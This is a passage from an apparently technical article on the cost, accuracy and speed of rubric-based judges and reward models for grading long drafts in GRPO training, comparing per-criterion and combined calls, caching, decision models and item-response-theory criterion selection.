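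A decision model can also grade the drafts. It reads the whole rubric at once and returns a probability for each permitted mark, without writing any text. Jev from TypeSafe costs $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider from Perplexity costs $0.02, with free output for both. Grading the 16 long drafts would cost about 0.7 cents with Jev and 0.4 cents with the Decider.

A scalar model doesn't write anything either, so these prices give a rough idea of when training one would pay off. If it cost the same to run as the Decider, it would save about 5.4 cents per group of long drafts compared with Luna's single calls. These savings would cover $500 of training costs after about 9,300 groups, but would take about 370,000 groups to cover $20,000 of preference labels. A small run of 50 steps with 32 prompts each has 1,600 groups, so a reward model built for that run alone would lose money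 even if the labels were free.

### Why five calls cost less than twice as much as one

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the cost of grading 1,021 texts, mostly chatbot dialogue, answers and learners' essays, with one call per criterion and with one call per text. Three inexpensive judges gave 5,003 verdicts, first with separate calls for each criterion and then with a single call for each text. The separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests and cost 1.82 times as much with Luna and 1.79 times as much with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they cost 1.56 times as much at list prices but only 1.23 times as much on the actual bills, partly because the two runs took place on different dates and a reseller sent their requests to different providers.

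Combining the calls reduced cost by less than it reduced the number of calls, mostly because of output. The judges had to give a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way, so output fell by only about a third. Each combined request also had about 1.6 times as many input tokens. Caching further reduced the cost of separate calls for Luna and DeepSeek, whose cost ratios would otherwise have been 2.36 and 1.83. But caching can't be the main explanation, because Gemini reported no cached input and its ratio was almost the same as Luna's.

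The cache almost never covered the text being graded. Each request put the criterion before the text, so requests about the same text differed before they reached it. Nearly 80% of Luna's input in separate calls qualified for the discount, but almost all of that was the general instructions. No text in the seven sets with graded scales was longer than 1,114 words, so paying full price for each rereading didn't add much. With 10,000-token drafts, most of the input would be the draft, and a developer who kept this order would pay about 37 cents in the example instead of 10. To get the lower price, a developer may also have to wait for the first call to be cached before sending the other nine, since simultaneous calls may each process the draft from scratch.

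The choice of judge affected the cost more than the number of calls did. The table scales up the prices for one set of learners' essays, marked on six criteria, to 320,000 essays. That is about as many texts as one pass over one of Gunjal and colleagues' training sets would produce.

| Judge | One call per criterion | One call per essay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11,700 | $6,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as billed | $2,300 | $1,800 |
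| GPT-5.6 Luna | $860 | $440 |
| Jev | – | $30 |

Gemini has higher prices than Luna, and across the whole study it also produced almost four times as much output in separate calls. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high widened the gap, increasing Luna's costs by 25% and Gemini's by 108%.

### Did the cheaper arrangement mark worse?

Combining the criteria into one call didn't lower overall accuracy. Agreement with the human marks rose by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Luna's and Gemini's gains came from the essays, where their agreement rose by 5.9 and 6.1 points. Without the essays, both did very slightly worse with combined calls, though the difference could be chance. Luna also lost 5.3 points on long answers to questions, so the effect depends on the task.

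Even on the essays, combining the criteria in one call did not improve accuracy on all of them. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Cohesion depends on how the parts of a text fit together, so a developer grading stories might want to check it in a separate call, even if the other criteria share one. About 24% of Luna's verdicts changed between separate and combined calls, compared with about 14% when an identical combined request was repeated on a smaller sample. The two arrangements are therefore somewhat different graders, and switching between them partway through training would change the reward.

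All three judges had low accuracy on the essays, between 14% and 30% in separate calls, mainly because they gave lower marks than the human raters. Shifting every draft's score equally has no effect in GRPO, so these figures probably understate how useful the judges would be in training.

The cheapest graders weren't always the least accurate. Jev matched the human mark on 13% of the essay criteria, about as often as Luna and DeepSeek did. The Decider matched it on 47%, and on 51% with a different question format, while individual human raters matched the other raters' marks 51% of the time. The researchers can't explain why the Decider did so well on the essays. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than its rivals in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, which covered nine sets and three rival judges, whichever way the rivals received the criteria.

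A developer can also let a decision model mark the criteria it is confident about and send the rest to a more expensive judge. With Jev marking first and the second judge marking the remaining criteria in separate calls, this matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. It did so on only four when the second judge marked whole rubrics, because one uncertain criterion was enough to send the whole text for regrading. On one set of dialogue replies, 38% of the verdicts went to the second judge, but they came from 82% of the replies. With long drafts, a developer would save little this way unless the uncertain verdicts were concentrated in a few drafts.

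### A $12 training run

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $12 for a whole training run. Autorubric is open-source software that runs rubric graders, by default with a separate call for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, a task that overlaps with writing but doesn't test literary quality. The run had 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight drafts per prompt, and the average rubric had 7.44 criteria.

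The $12 figure looks too low to use for budgeting. The run produced 12,800 drafts and needed about 95,000 verdicts, so $12 is 13 cents per thousand verdicts. In a later study by the same two researchers, a thousand verdicts cost 37 cents with Luna and $4.11 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The policy's answers to validation prompts averaged between 700 and 1,100 tokens. If the drafts were about as long, reading one for each verdict would take roughly 70 to 100 million tokens. Even if the instructions and output were free, $12 would cover only 12 to 17 cents per million tokens, compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash's price of 75 cents. Gemini 3 Flash is an older model with its own prices, and caching may have lowered the cost, but $12 may also not cover every call.

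About half the judging may have been unnecessary, because the best version tested came from step 25, when the average score on validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers tested the policy every five steps, which lets a developer stop once the score has clearly peaked. But when another judge graded new answers from the original and step-25 models, the gain was smaller, at 0.023, and could be chance. The developer should therefore use a second judge to decide when to stop.

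### Marking only the criteria that separate the drafts

If every draft passes a criterion, the grader has spent money on a verdict that doesn't affect training. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, avoid some of these verdicts with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. If a draft has quality z, then

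probability of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion. The method then estimates how much a verdict would reveal about the draft's quality:

information = a² × φ(u)² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

In this formula, u is a × (z − b), φ(u) is the height of the normal curve at u, and p is the probability of passing. When a is 1, a criterion provides 0.64 units of information if a draft has a 50% chance of passing it, and 0.12 if the chance is 98%. The grader first marks all the drafts on the criterion with the most total information. The method then updates its estimates of the drafts' quality, picks the next criterion and repeats until it reaches the limit.

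With the full rubric, the new method scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO. With only half the criteria marked, the share of criteria its policy met was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO's on the full rubric, so halving the number of verdicts lost nearly all of that gain. Some of the loss may have come from freezing the network in the half-rubric version. Yazdani and colleagues ran each version once, on medical, scientific and general prompts rather than creative writing.

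For long drafts, marking all the criteria in a single call saves more than the method does. In the example, marking five of the ten criteria in separate uncached calls takes 844,000 input tokens, nearly five times as many as marking all ten together. If the cache covers the draft, skipping five criteria reduces the total from the equivalent of 327,200 full-price tokens to 239,200, a saving of 27%. The method is most useful to a developer who already has a good reason to grade each criterion separately.

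The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so that a better draft is more likely to pass each one. This may not hold for fiction, because making a story funnier can make it less moving. The method also tends to skip criteria that nearly every draft passes, and some of those may be compulsory. If 98% of price notices give the right date, a date check looks uninformative, but the company still needs to catch the other 2%.

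### When does training wait for the grader?

GRPO can't calculate advantages until the grader has scored every draft in a group. A scalar model can read a draft's tokens in parallel, but the policy has to write them one at a time, so reading a long draft is usually much faster than writing it if the models are similar in size. Grading is more likely to delay training when the grader also writes a lot, or when a provider limits the number of calls.

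For 16 drafts of 1,000 tokens, the policy writes 16,000 tokens. A rubric grader that gives ten verdicts per draft would write more than 105,000 tokens if it used about 660 per verdict, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in separate calls. With 10,000-token drafts, the policy would write 160,000 tokens and the grader still about 105,000. Long drafts take more compute to grade, but a grader that writes explanations may be less of a bottleneck in training when drafts are long.

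Bhattarai and colleagues say that judge calls took up most of the time in each training step. Each step had 64 prompts with 32 answers each, so it needed 2,048 calls even with the whole rubric in one call. If each call took five seconds, which is typical of Luna's whole-rubric calls on short texts, and 32 ran at once, grading would take more than five minutes per step. With ten separate calls per answer, it would take almost an hour. Running more calls at once reduces the time without increasing the cost, until the developer reaches the provider's limit or runs out of GPUs.

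The average call time understates the delay that slow calls cause. When DeepSeek marked whole rubrics on the learners' essays, one call in ten took more than about two minutes. If slow calls occur at random, a group of 16 drafts has about an 81% chance of including at least one, and the whole group has to wait for it. A developer can reduce the delay by grading each draft as soon as the policy finishes it. A time limit also helps, provided that a timeout doesn't count as a bad mark.

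Some ways of saving money make grading slower. The method from Yazdani and colleagues needs the verdicts on one criterion before it can choose the next, so five criteria take five rounds of calls, while a grader that marks all ten separately can send every call at once. Reading only the first 2,000 tokens of each draft would save both time and money, reducing the scalar model's input from 168,000 tokens to 40,000, but the policy would get no reward for a good ending.
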